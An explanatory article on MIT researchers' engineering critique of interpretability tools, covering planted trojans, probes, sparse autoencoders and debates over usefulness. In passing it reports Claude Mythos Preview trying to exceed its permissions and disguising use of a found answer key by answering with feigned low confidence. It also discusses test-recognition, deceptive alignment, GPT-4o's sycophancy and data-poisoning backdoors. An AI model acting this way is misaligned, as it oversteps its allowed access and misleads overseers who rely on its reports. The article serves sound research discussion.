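# The engineering critique of interpretability research from MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group

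## Interpretability tools and the MIT group that questioned them

Interpretability research is the part of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. An automatic training process sets the weights, so no programmer writes the rules that the network follows. Researchers have developed many tools for looking inside networks, partly out of scientific curiosity and partly in the hope of catching dangerous faults before they do harm. Since 2022, Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who build interpretability tools themselves, have argued that this work has given engineers little they can use. They say a good tool is one that beats other methods at a practical job such as finding a bug.

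### What a test score can miss

Developers usually evaluate a network on a test set, a collection of inputs kept out of training for which they already know the right answers. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed over 300 works on the internal structure of networks, and started from the weaknesses of this method. A test set rarely covers everything a system meets in use, and it tends to leave out adversarial inputs, which are designed to make the system fail. It can also reward a bad solution. Photographs of forks often show food, so a network that learns to name objects from photographs will come to associate forks with food. Test photographs from the same source also tend to show forks with food, so this shortcut raises the network's score.

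The MIT group deliberately created a starker example. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 12 faults into a standard image classifier, which sorts pictures into 1,000 classes. One fault made the network answer "bullfrog" when a small smiley-face emoji appeared anywhere in the picture, and it worked 95.8% of the time. With all 12 faults in place, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so someone who received the finished network and its score would have had little reason to suspect that an emoji could change its answer.

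Interpretability tools give people information about how a network produces its outputs, beyond its test score. Räuker and colleagues hoped that such tools would let people search a model for flaws without deciding beforehand which flaws to test for, and then fix the ones they found. They also mentioned using the tools to determine who is responsible when a system fails, and to learn new things about a subject from a model that outperforms human experts. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Casper described the main use of interpretability as finding bugs and guiding their repair. He agreed that basic discoveries about networks are also valuable, but thought AI safety researchers were already spending most of their effort on them.

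Researchers have since gained another reason to look inside language models. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can check it for signs of trouble. This works only if the model writes down the important reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, from the AI developer Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore wants monitors that inspect the model's internal state.

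### The tools

Most of these tools work with a network's activations, which are the numbers its units (neurons) compute for a given input. Activations change with every picture or sentence, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends.

A saliency method, or feature attribution method, marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. If a network answers "bullfrog" when shown a photograph of a wallet with the emoji stuck on it, a good saliency map would highlight the emoji. But the user must already have a picture with the emoji in it, and might then spot the fault just by looking at the network's answers.

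Feature visualisation is one kind of feature synthesis, which means constructing inputs from scratch that cause a chosen response in the model. The researcher picks a neuron, and a computer adjusts an image step by step until that neuron responds as strongly as possible. For the neuron that stands for "bullfrog", the researcher would expect frog-like shapes, and a round smiling face among them would suggest that something was wrong.

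Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the computation inside a network from its neurons, weights or activations. A basic technique is ablation, switching off part of the network and watching what changes. Räuker and colleagues give the example of a neuron that seems to detect dogs. If the network depends on that neuron, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising dogs. This check is useful because some neurons respond to things in the input but contribute nothing the network needs.

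A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together perform one identifiable task. For example, to answer "What is the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower?", a language model has to get from the tower to France and from France to the euro, although the word "France" appears in neither the question nor the answer. A full account of the circuit would say which neurons handle each step and how they connect. A 2026 guide to interpretability tools on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment on this kind of question. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that finds the direction in a model's activations that most pushes the model towards a given word. They found "France" active on the way to the answer, and when they replaced it with "China", the answer changed to match. This showed that the model relied on the intermediate step, but not which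 neurons handled each step or how they connected.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one concept. Astral Codex Ten explains the idea with a model of three neurons. If their average activations over many texts about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35, those numbers define a direction, and the probe measures how far a new set of activations points the same way. One easy method is to multiply the two lists number by number and add the products. A text with activations of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.3 then scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.665 and is probably about cats. A text with activations of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.035 and is probably about something else.

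Real probes use thousands of numbers and look for less everyday concepts. Anthropic trained one to detect whether its model Claude Mythos Preview was treating a situation as a test, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has recognised the test. The probe flagged this between 8% and 17% of the time. However, a probe can detect only the concept its makers chose, and it may miss that concept in contexts unlike its training data.

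Sparse autoencoders grew out of a difficulty with single neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no one label fits them. The concepts seem to lie in combinations: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of a very large set. If x is the list of activations for one input, the SAE approximates it as

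x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f is the strength of one feature on this input, and b is a constant. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild x accurately while keeping almost all the f's at zero. Researchers hope that each feature will then match a single concept. They label each feature after training by looking at the inputs on which it is active, so they don't have to name the concepts in advance. In May 2024 Anthropic reported doing this at scale on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model it was already selling.

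Feature labels have proved less reliable than they first appeared. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams have obtained different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" may also respond to text that is vaguely awestruck or has no visible connection to God. Even an accurate label can mislead an engineer about the effect of suppressing a feature. When Anthropic studied cases in which Mythos Preview tried to exceed its permissions, it found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, probably because it had been using them to detect danger and restrain its behaviour.

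Some newer tools produce sentences instead of labels. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to turn another model's activations into plain English. In one test, Mythos Preview came across an answer key by accident. The verbaliser's text described a decision to avoid suspicion by answering correctly but with low confidence, which is how the model answered. A natural language autoencoder also turns the English back into activations, which gives some check on how much the description left out. Neither tool shows how it produced its description, and a verbaliser tends to guess when it lacks the information.

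Research goals have changed along with the tools. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms but now favours work that can help safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant in June.

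### Trojans and baselines

All of these methods can produce a plausible picture, label or sentence about a network even when nobody knows how the network really works. To check a method, a researcher needs a case where the right answer is already known. The MIT group created such cases by planting trojans in networks. A trojan is a hidden association that makes a model give a chosen wrong output when a particular trigger appears in the input. In the "bullfrog" example, the trigger is the emoji added to the picture.

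Casper and colleagues planted their trojans by data poisoning, or tampering with a small share of the training examples. For one trojan, they took photographs that happened to contain a fork and relabeled them "cicada", changing about one training image in 1,500. The network then labeled 30.8% of the fork pictures in a separate set "cicada". This trojan was much weaker than the emoji one, but perhaps closer to the faults that networks pick up on their own, since nobody had pasted anything into the pictures.

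Security researchers also study trojans, which they often call backdoors, and worry most about triggers that people cannot see. The MIT group chose visible triggers because it wanted to know whether a tool would help a person discover them. Casper told Filan that the problem also resembles deceptive alignment, a feared situation in which a model behaves well throughout testing but badly once a condition arises that the testers never tried. The resemblance is limited, since trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, and Casper and colleagues treat success at finding them as one imperfect piece of evidence that a tool is useful.

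A fair test must also include a baseline, the simpler or more usual method that a tool must beat on the same task, because a cruder method might have found the trigger too. For saliency methods, Casper and colleagues used an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using the network. If a saliency map locates the emoji no better than the edge detector does, its user has learned very little about the network. For an SAE meant to recognise harmful requests, an ordinary probe would be a natural baseline. The group's standard for a good tool is competitive usefulness, which means doing a practical task better than the available baselines.

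### The group and its main works

Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor at MIT, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group in the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with the goals and values of their users and of society. According to Hadfield-Menell, the group's interests extend beyond interpretability to learning from human feedback and the social structures needed to oversee AI.

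Casper, who was a doctoral student under Hadfield-Menell, is the Algorithmic Alignment Group's main author on interpretability. The group's publication list also includes his constructive work. In 2022 he was first author of a paper that used adversarial images as interpretability tools. Another paper he led that year, on automated diagnostics for image classifiers, won a best-paper award at a machine learning safety workshop. His interest in finding faults later led him to the question of what outside auditors are allowed to see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs.

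Alongside the papers, Casper wrote *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (EIS), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, where he uses the name scasper. He planned 12 parts and published them within two weeks. He added three more as the field developed, starting with *EIS XIII* (2024), which is headed "Part 13 of 12".

| Date | Work | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | *Toward Transparent AI* | Räuker and colleagues (four authors) | Survey of research on the insides of networks |
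| 9–23 February 2023 | EIS I–XII | Casper | Critique of interpretability research and proposals for it |
| 2023 | *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks* | Casper and colleagues (seven authors) | Benchmark with planted trojans |
| 21 May 2024 | *EIS XIII* | Casper | Anthropic's SAE research |
| June 2024 | *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* | Casper and colleagues (21 authors) | Access for auditors |
| 11 October 2024 | EIS XIV | Casper | Whether mechanistic interpretability is close to practical use |
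| 17 March 2025 | EIS XV | Casper | A new proof of concept for useful interpretability |

In the first post, *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Casper says that all the opinions and mistakes are his own. He also calls interpretability research "not very productive", and admits that he worded the claim as bait. His co-authors had already made a nearly as strong claim with him in the 2022 survey, where they called the state of the field "largely unproductive". Other claims are Casper's alone. In *EIS XIII*, for instance, he wondered whether "safety washing" (research that serves to make a company look responsible) explained Anthropic's interpretability programme better than practical safety work did.

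Casper kept working with the people he criticised. He co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Casper has since left MIT. Harvard Kennedy School lists him as an assistant professor of public policy, following his doctorate and a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute. His research focus has also shifted, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is a faculty associate, lists it as AI safeguards, incidents and governance. Introducing a 2026 interview with him, Shapira reports that Casper favours taxes and regulation to restrain the leading AI companies and would prefer less research on AI alignment.

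## The argument that a good interpretation is a useful one

The case for competitive usefulness has roughly this shape:

1. Most interpretations of a neural network have no ground truth, meaning no known right answer to compare them with.
2. Without one, researchers fall back on intuition and treat a hypothesis about the network as a conclusion.
3. Numbers alone don't solve this. If every paper invents its own measure, its authors can choose one that flatters their tool.
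4. People want interpretations for practical purposes such as finding and fixing faults, and they can check whether a tool helped with that even if nobody knows how the network really works.

Conclusion: an interpretation is good to the extent that it helps someone do a practical job better than other methods would.

The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise. Räuker and colleagues state it conditionally, saying that if the tools are ultimately for engineers who diagnose and debug networks, researchers should design and evaluate them for that purpose. Someone who wants to understand networks for another reason, or who expects uses nobody can name yet, could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

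### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea predates the MIT group's work, and the group credits its sources. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers gave varied and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models, and that many papers declared a model interpretable without further explanation. In a passage that *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) quotes, Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between the formal objective that training optimises and what the model's users care about, which includes things they "struggle to model formally".

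In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that most evaluation amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three more careful kinds. Application-grounded evaluation measures whether explanations help people do a real job better, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as predicting a model's output from an explanation of it. Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a stand-in measure, such as how few features an explanation involves. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the real job gave the strongest evidence, but they accepted stand-ins for methods that were not yet mature. As a baseline, they wanted to use how well people do the job with explanations from other people.

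In 2020, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people usually want interpretability as a means to some further end, and that there may be other ways to reach that end. Casper quotes the argument in *EIS II*, the second post of his sequence, including the warning that "the focus on interpretability artificially constrains the solution space". The argument is close to the idea of competitive usefulness, which compares an interpretability tool with any method that does the same job, whether or not that method counts as interpretability. The MIT group's contribution was mostly to turn the idea into tests that researchers could run, and to urge it on people working on AI safety.

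### Why intuition and home-made measures fall short

Researchers who label a neuron's function have no known correct answer to check the label against. They can judge whether it seems right, but Räuker and colleagues point out that very plausible explanations often fail simple checks or have easy counterexamples. Some researchers have nonetheless proposed scoring explanations partly by how satisfying people find them.

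Casper thinks that rewarding tools whose output looks sensible does more damage than a few wrong labels. He invokes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Researchers who reward tools this way will get tools that explain simple, easily grasped mechanisms but may not help with the difficult faults that matter most for safety. For example, a method that ties a concept to a weighted combination of neurons is strictly more general than one that ties it to a single neuron, but the single-neuron explanation is neater.

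Showing only the best examples can make a less useful tool look better. Suppose one tool gives an attractive, accurate picture for one neuron in ten and nonsense for the rest, while another gives a dull but usable answer for six in ten. The first would produce more impressive examples, but someone looking for an unknown fault would want the second, since the fault could be anywhere in the network. Räuker and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test their tools on neurons or tasks chosen at random, or chosen by someone trying to make the tool fail.

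Quantitative results can mislead too. Researchers train many tools to meet some target, and often report how close the tools came. An SAE can meet its training objective perfectly and still be useless for finding a fault. Casper admits that his own earlier work on clusters of neurons relied only on proxy measures.

Not everyone accepts the first premise. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. On their account, faithfulness (how well an explanation fits the model) is well defined. If they are right, researchers could score an interpretation on its truth without considering its usefulness.

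One way of doing this is to take a component that someone claims to have explained, replace it with a simple program that does what the explanation describes, and see how much worse the model gets:

share explained = (E₀ − E₁) / (E₀ − E₂)

Here E₂ is the original model's error, E₁ is its error when the program replaces the component, and E₀ is its error when the component always gives its average output. If E₂ is 3.1, E₁ is 3.3 and E₀ is 3.5, the explanation accounts for 0.2 / 0.4, or half, of what the component contributes.

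AI safety researchers debate this measure in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue. One part of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, seems to stop the model from copying earlier words too readily. One researcher reports that a loose version of this explanation accounted for 77% of the part's contribution, and a more specific version for 30–40%.

Another participant objects that an explanation can score highly and still miss everything important. By the same kind of measure, GPT-2 Small achieves most of GPT-4's performance, because so much of predicting text is basic grammar. An explanation that accounted for 90% of GPT-4's performance might therefore cover only what a tiny model can do and leave out whatever makes GPT-4 worrying. One estimate in the dialogue is that an explanation would have to account for about 98% of GPT-4's performance to do better than GPT-3.5.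 The reply is that the two models may differ in a few crucial places, which a partial explanation could still capture.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi may be right that faithfulness is well defined, but an engineer can't tell from a faithfulness score of 77% or even 90% whether the missing part is the dangerous part.

### The dog neuron

Casper uses a single neuron in an image classifier to show what better evidence would look like. He runs feature visualisation on the neuron, and the picture looks like dogs to him. It is reasonable to hypothesise that the neuron responds to dogs, but he has not yet tested this.

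Next he shows the network some photographs and finds that the neuron responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. He has now made a prediction and confirmed it, but a neuron can respond to dogs while doing something more complicated. A participant in the dialogue raises the same doubt about a language model's "French neuron", which is active on French text. The neuron might detect French, or it might do something obscure that only comes up in French.

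Then Casper switches the neuron off. The network can no longer classify dogs correctly, even in pictures unlike those in its training data, but it does as well as before on everything else. The unfamiliar pictures are important because, as Räuker and colleagues warn, an interpretation is only valid for the kind of data it was tested on.

Casper is satisfied at this point, perhaps too soon by his own standard. Few people want a network that can't recognise dogs, and he hasn't compared switching off the neuron with another way to get the same result, such as retraining the network on mislabelled dogs. The example turns a guess into a tested causal claim, which is progress, but nobody has yet done a job better because of it.

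### Three tests

Casper accepts three kinds of practical success, each in competition with other ways of doing the same thing:

- The interpretation helps people predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs. They might design an input that makes it fail, or discover the trigger of a trojan.
- It guides a change to the network, such as removing a trojan cleanly or altering some behaviour by hand.
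- It lets people abandon the network and use something simpler that does the same non-trivial job, such as a decision tree or a short program.

A tool would pass the first test on the classifier with the "bullfrog" trojan if it led someone to suspect smiley faces before anyone had seen the emoji fool the network. To pass the second, it would have to help them remove the association without damaging the rest of the classifier. The third would be much harder, since it would require a simpler program that sorts pictures as well as the network does. Casper says the three tests cover every possibility, because one can work with the inputs, work with the network, or get rid of the network.

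If interpretability is a means to an end, an interpretation can be judged by its usefulness, without agreement about what a neuron "really" does. A partly false account could pass if its errors didn't affect the task it was used for. An account could also be true and still fail because another method did the same job with less effort.

A shared benchmark would also address the third premise, because researchers could no longer choose their own measure. Räuker and colleagues hoped for something like ImageNet, the image classification contest that drove rapid progress in the 2010s. They noted that this progress came from combining many techniques, and suspected that interpretability tools would also work better together.

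### The gorilla parable

In 2015 users found that one of Google's image recognition systems often labelled Black people as gorillas. *EIS II* opens with an invented story about two researchers who try to fix it. Alice, a highly skilled mechanistic interpretability researcher, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process the faces and bodies of humans and gorillas. She publishes a detailed account of them with five kinds of evidence. Someone else then edits the model following her account, and it starts classifying many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training data, notices how few Black people are in it, and suggests retraining the model on more representative data. This mostly solves the problem without side effects.

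Casper argues that engineers should judge every kind of solution by the same standard. Alice's work was harder and would make a better paper, but those things don't count in its favor. He also doesn't want a firm line between interpretability and everything else. An engineer can use whichever facts about a model help, whether "this model gets 85% of the data right", "the dataset has this bias, so the model probably does too" or "these neurons form a circuit responsible for X".

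Defining interpretability so broadly is somewhat awkward, because if inspecting the training data counts, then Bob is doing interpretability research too, and very productively. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote in the comments on Casper's introductory post that understanding what an AI is doing by any means seemed very likely to be useful, but that the value of mechanistic interpretability was much more open to dispute. Casper's complaint makes most sense if it is about tools that study a network's insides, with work like Bob's as the baseline.

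The parable isn't evidence that simple methods usually win, because Casper invented both outcomes. A commenter on *EIS II* pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything as a gorilla. This was cruder than Bob's idea and removed a category from the system, but a fair comparison of Alice's work with the alternatives would have to include it.

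Casper anticipates the reply that mechanistic interpretability deserves special treatment because it might catch an AI that is secretly waiting to betray its users. He answers that AI can do immense harm without deception, and that other methods may also detect deception. Only experiments can settle the second claim, which is the important one.

### Five tiers of rigour

In October 2024 Casper sorted safety-oriented interpretability work into five tiers. He didn't apply them to the dog neuron, but it would go roughly like this:

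| Tier | What researchers have done | The dog neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pontification | Looked at their results and asserted what they mean | "It looks like dogs" |
| 2. Basic science | Made a prediction, usually a simple one, and confirmed it | It responds more to dogs than to other things |
| 3. Streetlight or toy demo | Done a useful type of task, but in a toy setting or on a case that suits the tool | Switching it off stops the network recognising dogs |
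| 4. Useful engineering | Done a useful task better than other machine learning techniques can | Studying it leads to a better repair of a real fault than retraining does |
| 5. Net safety benefit | Shown that the tool reduces risk more than it helps people build riskier AI | Tools of this kind make AI safer overall |

Casper uses "streetlight demo" to mean a demonstration on a task chosen because the tool was likely to work there. The term alludes to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where they can see. He thought that several recent papers were strong examples of the third tier and that researchers had only just reached the fourth.

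His example of fourth-tier work was a 2023 study of AlphaZero, a chess-playing AI. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the network and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. The study doesn't fit Casper's three tests well, because it benefited the players without the researchers having to predict a failure, edit AlphaZero or replace it. The tests seem to cover what an engineer might do to a network, but not everything a person might gain from one.

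The fifth tier changes the standard. In February 2023 another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked Casper about dual use, the risk that safety research also helps people build more powerful AI. Casper replied that interpretability was probably less risky in this way than some other alignment techniques, and that by usefulness he mostly meant fairly simple debugging. By October 2024 he thought useful tools might be close. He sometimes wondered whether he should have worried less about mechanistic interpretability failing and more about what would happen if it succeeded. He still expected it to favour defence, since removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But he had very limited confidence that the leading AI companies would use it only for good. He wrote that the field would have been a waste from a safety standpoint if it never reached the fifth tier.

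Usefulness is then necessary but not sufficient. The fear of misuse has little evidence so far. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) warned that successful interpretability could speed up AI development, but in a later review of the post judged that warning probably wrong. It is still hard to see how anyone would measure a net safety benefit, and Casper expected the companies' secrecy to make this harder.

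### Is it too early to ask for useful tools?

A reader of *EIS II* pointed out that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect, but people judged them separately and the technology eventually became impressive. Perhaps interpretability tools deserve the same patience.

Greenblatt gave a more careful version of this objection. Useful tools might be missing because researchers have a clear plan and are still working on parts of it, because they have only a rough feeling that this sort of work has to help, or because they are in the field for interest, status or pay. Greenblatt wouldn't worry much if there were a clear plan, because people could check whether the field was on track. A rough feeling was more troubling, because a lot of effort could be misdirected without anyone noticing. Greenblatt thought such feelings were very common among people who worked on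 interpretability to reduce extreme risks, though acting on them was not necessarily a bad bet.

Casper found the idea of a clear plan plausible and asked for an example. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggested superposition, the overlap of concepts within neurons that sparse autoencoders are meant to untangle. Superposition makes circuits in language models hard to trace, and Nanda said this was why Anthropic's team was working on it. It is a good example, partly because it sets a definite point, the arrival of sparse autoencoders, after which it was fair to ask what they were useful for.

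Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejected the demand for a plan altogether. In a reply to Charbel-Raphaël's post, Ngo asked readers to imagine having to describe the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, or Galileo having to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo argued that safety researchers spend too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and too little pursuing questions on which they can get quick feedback from reality. Charbel-Raphaël later conceded part of this, writing that the post had dismissed the value of understanding how models work.

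Ngo's argument is a good defence of having some researchers work this way. It doesn't establish how many should, since one could make the same case for almost any curiosity-driven research programme. Ngo also agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Casper's position is close to Ngo's. He objects to the share of effort that exploratory work takes up, not to the work itself, and he wants researchers to label it honestly and be able to explain how it might lead to something practical.

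One participant in the dialogue on mechanistic interpretability offers what may be the best compromise. The participant is happy to have an "industrial policy" for the field, supporting promising methods before they can compete, as a government might support a new industry. But someone must still eventually compare these methods with others. Until then, the participant wants each line of research to have either a task on which it improves over time or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

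### Toy problems

Scientists often begin with a simple case because they can control it. In a small network trained on an easy task, researchers may be able to work out the whole mechanism and check it thoroughly, and they can study one difficulty at a time. Doshi-Velez and Kim defended simplified tasks for human experiments on similar grounds.

Casper replies that toy problems tend to remove the main difficulty of mechanistic interpretability, which is coming up with a good hypothesis about what a network computes. If a person could write down a simple solution to the task, the researcher can guess the hypothesis. But people use neural networks precisely for tasks where they can't write down the solution, so the dangerous faults of advanced systems are unlikely to come from mechanisms that are easy to guess. The human labour is also a problem, because experts have sometimes needed many hours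 to explain a small network doing something very simple.

Methods that work on a small scale may also fail on a larger one. Räuker and colleagues mention capsule networks, which are easier to interpret than the usual image classifiers. They performed impressively on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but by 2022 nobody had made them competitive on the much harder ImageNet.

This is a strong reply to anyone who presents a toy result as evidence that a method will work on large models. It is weaker against someone who uses a toy model to study a difficulty that large models clearly share, such as superposition. The MIT group's own trojans are also artificial, but whoever searches for one doesn't know the answer in advance, and so still faces the difficulty of forming a hypothesis.

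### Does theory pay off later?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) is more optimistic about the field. Potts compares an AI researcher who sees no need for theory to an epidemiologist with no need for genetics. Number theory looked irrelevant before modern encryption, and many people once dismissed neural networks as a dead end.

These examples show that a neglected field can turn out to matter a great deal, but not how often this happens, since nobody lists the neglected fields that stayed irrelevant. Potts also has evidence from interpretability itself. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a new attribution method and used it to find an image classifier that beat the best existing ones. More recently, research on induction heads, the parts of language models that continue repeated patterns, helped people design better models of another type. Potts also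 counts many less formal studies of how networks behave as interpretability, and credits such work with improvements that let language models handle much longer texts.

Casper could accept much of this, because in these cases analysis led to something that worked better. They also show a problem with using "useful" as a single standard. The improvements all made AI more capable, so they could count as useful engineering in Casper's fourth tier, but his fifth tier would require some reason to think they also made AI safer.

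Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. As of August 2025, Potts could not point to a success story for interpretability in this area, and gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had found a circuit or used mechanistic analysis at any point.

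Potts then asks what someone would do if their livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks. Potts would rely on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, but would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because such tests would eventually start to fail as the stakes rose and attackers tried harder. Potts is therefore arguing for funding interpretability research before it can compete with these tests, while still judging what to rely on today by its usefulness.

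### When the metric replaces the understanding

If every interpretability team had to beat a baseline, the field might gradually stop trying to understand networks. Studying a network's insides takes time and computing power that rivals who work only with inputs and outputs don't need. If both groups are judged by the same metric, a project that teaches people something true about networks but doesn't improve the score will struggle to survive. Critics of the usefulness standard have called this a trap in which researchers would be too slow to win on the metric and too busy chasing it to do good science. Goodhart's law therefore applies to measuring success on useful tasks as well as to judging interpretations by how appealing their visualizations are.

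This may be the most serious objection, and it has support in the sources the MIT group credits. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, or write down a definition of fairness that covers every case. If they could, they would test the model against that list or definition and wouldn't need an interpretation. A benchmark for interpretability tools therefore has to measure how well the tools help with problems that are hard to measure.

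Planted faults solve part of this problem. The examiner knows the answer, but the person using the tool doesn't know what to look for, much like an engineer with a real model. Some failures are also easy to recognise but hard to specify. Räuker and colleagues note that no dataset contains every kind of offensive sentence, but people can usually recognise one when they see it, so a tool that produced new examples would be valuable. But developers could tune their tools to the kinds of fault that examiners tend to plant, so the tasks would have to keep changing, and some would have to involve faults that arose naturally.

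A deeper disagreement remains about what the field is for. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* contrasts Nanda, who now wants researchers to judge progress by feedback from real models, with Leo Gao, who defends a long-term bet on fully explaining how a network produces a behaviour. Gao expects deep understanding to carry over when models change. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) likewise argue that explaining an AI system piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires understanding the whole.

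If Gao is right, though, the advantage should eventually show up on practical tasks. An engineer could use an interpretation to fix one version of a model, then try the same approach on the next. A deep explanation should still work on the next version more often than a shallow trick. This would also test usefulness, but it would be slower and more expensive than most benchmarks.

### Interpretability for verification

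Finding some of a model's faults doesn't show that it has no others, but some researchers hope mechanistic interpretability will let them establish that a model will always, or never, behave in a certain way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues more modestly that better interpretability could help people set bounds on the errors a model might make, which would allow the model to be used where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

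This goal is compatible with the usefulness standard. A reliable bound on a model's errors would be very useful, and a tool that provided one would easily beat a baseline that couldn't. But Casper doubts that the hope of getting one justifies much of today's research. Other researchers have tried for years to prove things about neural networks, and as of early 2023 engineers did not ordinarily use their methods. Networks also behave unexpectedly after tiny changes to their inputs, often too small for a person to see, and an explanation that is right about typical inputs could easily miss this behavior.

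A participant in the dialogue who is otherwise fairly hopeful about mechanistic interpretability has a similar doubt about the proposal to list all of a model's features and check that none is deceptive. The participant thinks this would need something like 99.9% coverage before anyone could be confident that the model was safe. Charbel-Raphaël adds that a feature for lying isn't proof of lying, since a model may need it just to recognise lies in what it reads. The absence of such a feature may not be reassuring either. If a model has a hidden trigger for deceptive behaviour, and researchers train their sparse autoencoder only on text without that trigger, Charbel-Raphaël expects the list to contain no feature for the deception.

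## What the group found by reviewing published research

To show that the field was failing the usefulness standard for judging interpretability tools, the MIT group had to review published research. The 2022 survey covered this research broadly. In February 2023, Casper followed it with a spot check of conference papers and a much closer reading of the best-known mechanistic work.

### The survey

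Räuker and colleagues covered only methods that explain a network's internal parts. They left out saliency methods applied to inputs and anything that treats the network as a sealed box, though they thought many of those methods had major advantages. They sorted the 300-odd works by the part of the network that each method explains:

- Weights. A researcher can, for instance, search for the smallest set of weights that a network needs for one task.
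- Individual neurons. The simplest method is to collect the inputs that excite a neuron most.
- Subnetworks, which include circuits.
- Latent representations, meaning the pattern of activations across a whole layer. Probes belong here.

Within each group, Räuker and colleagues separated intrinsic methods, which are applied during training to make a network easier to study, from post hoc methods, which are applied after training. Almost any intrinsic method can be combined with almost any post hoc one. Yet they knew of no work that thoroughly examined how different methods interact, and most researchers studied their methods one at a time.

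They also listed hazards for each group of methods. For example, many weights and neurons contribute almost nothing, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Any method that relies on a dataset will miss whatever the dataset leaves out.

They found that a great many researchers evaluated a method only by inspecting its output. They called cherry-picking "pervasive" and cited a dozen works in which a method performed well on only a fraction of cases. Most successes with circuits involved toy models and intensive work by experts. They did find exceptions, in which researchers had used interpretability tools to design inputs that fooled a network, edit a fact stored in a language model, or uncover a bias.

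Räuker and colleagues didn't count how many papers had each fault, so their review shows that the faults exist and are easy to find, but not how common they are. "Largely unproductive" is the judgement of four people who had read a lot. Hase and Shen were more positive in an earlier review, *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*. They saw clear progress, since researchers could sometimes identify the concept a neuron represented or find the training examples behind a particular prediction. The two reviews are compatible because Hase and Shen were mostly asking what the methods could do, while the MIT group was asking whether something else did it better.

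### Four papers from one conference

Casper wanted examples that nobody could accuse him of choosing. He took NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and looked up every paper accepted in 2021 with "interpretability" in its title. There were four:

- Kong and Chaudhuri studied which training examples most influence a type of network that generates images. They checked that each example counted as influential for itself, showed pairs of similar-looking pictures, and tried the method on spotting unusual inputs, where it worked slightly.
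- Arenas and colleagues designed a formal language for stating facts about models. Their only experiments timed how long a computer took to check such statements on decision trees.
- Pan and colleagues sped up an image model by skipping redundant parts of the picture. They also presented the parts it kept as an explanation, and called this "obviously" better than the alternatives on the evidence of some example images.
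- Ismail and colleagues trained networks to give cleaner saliency maps. They measured the maps' quality numerically, but didn't connect it to any practical use.

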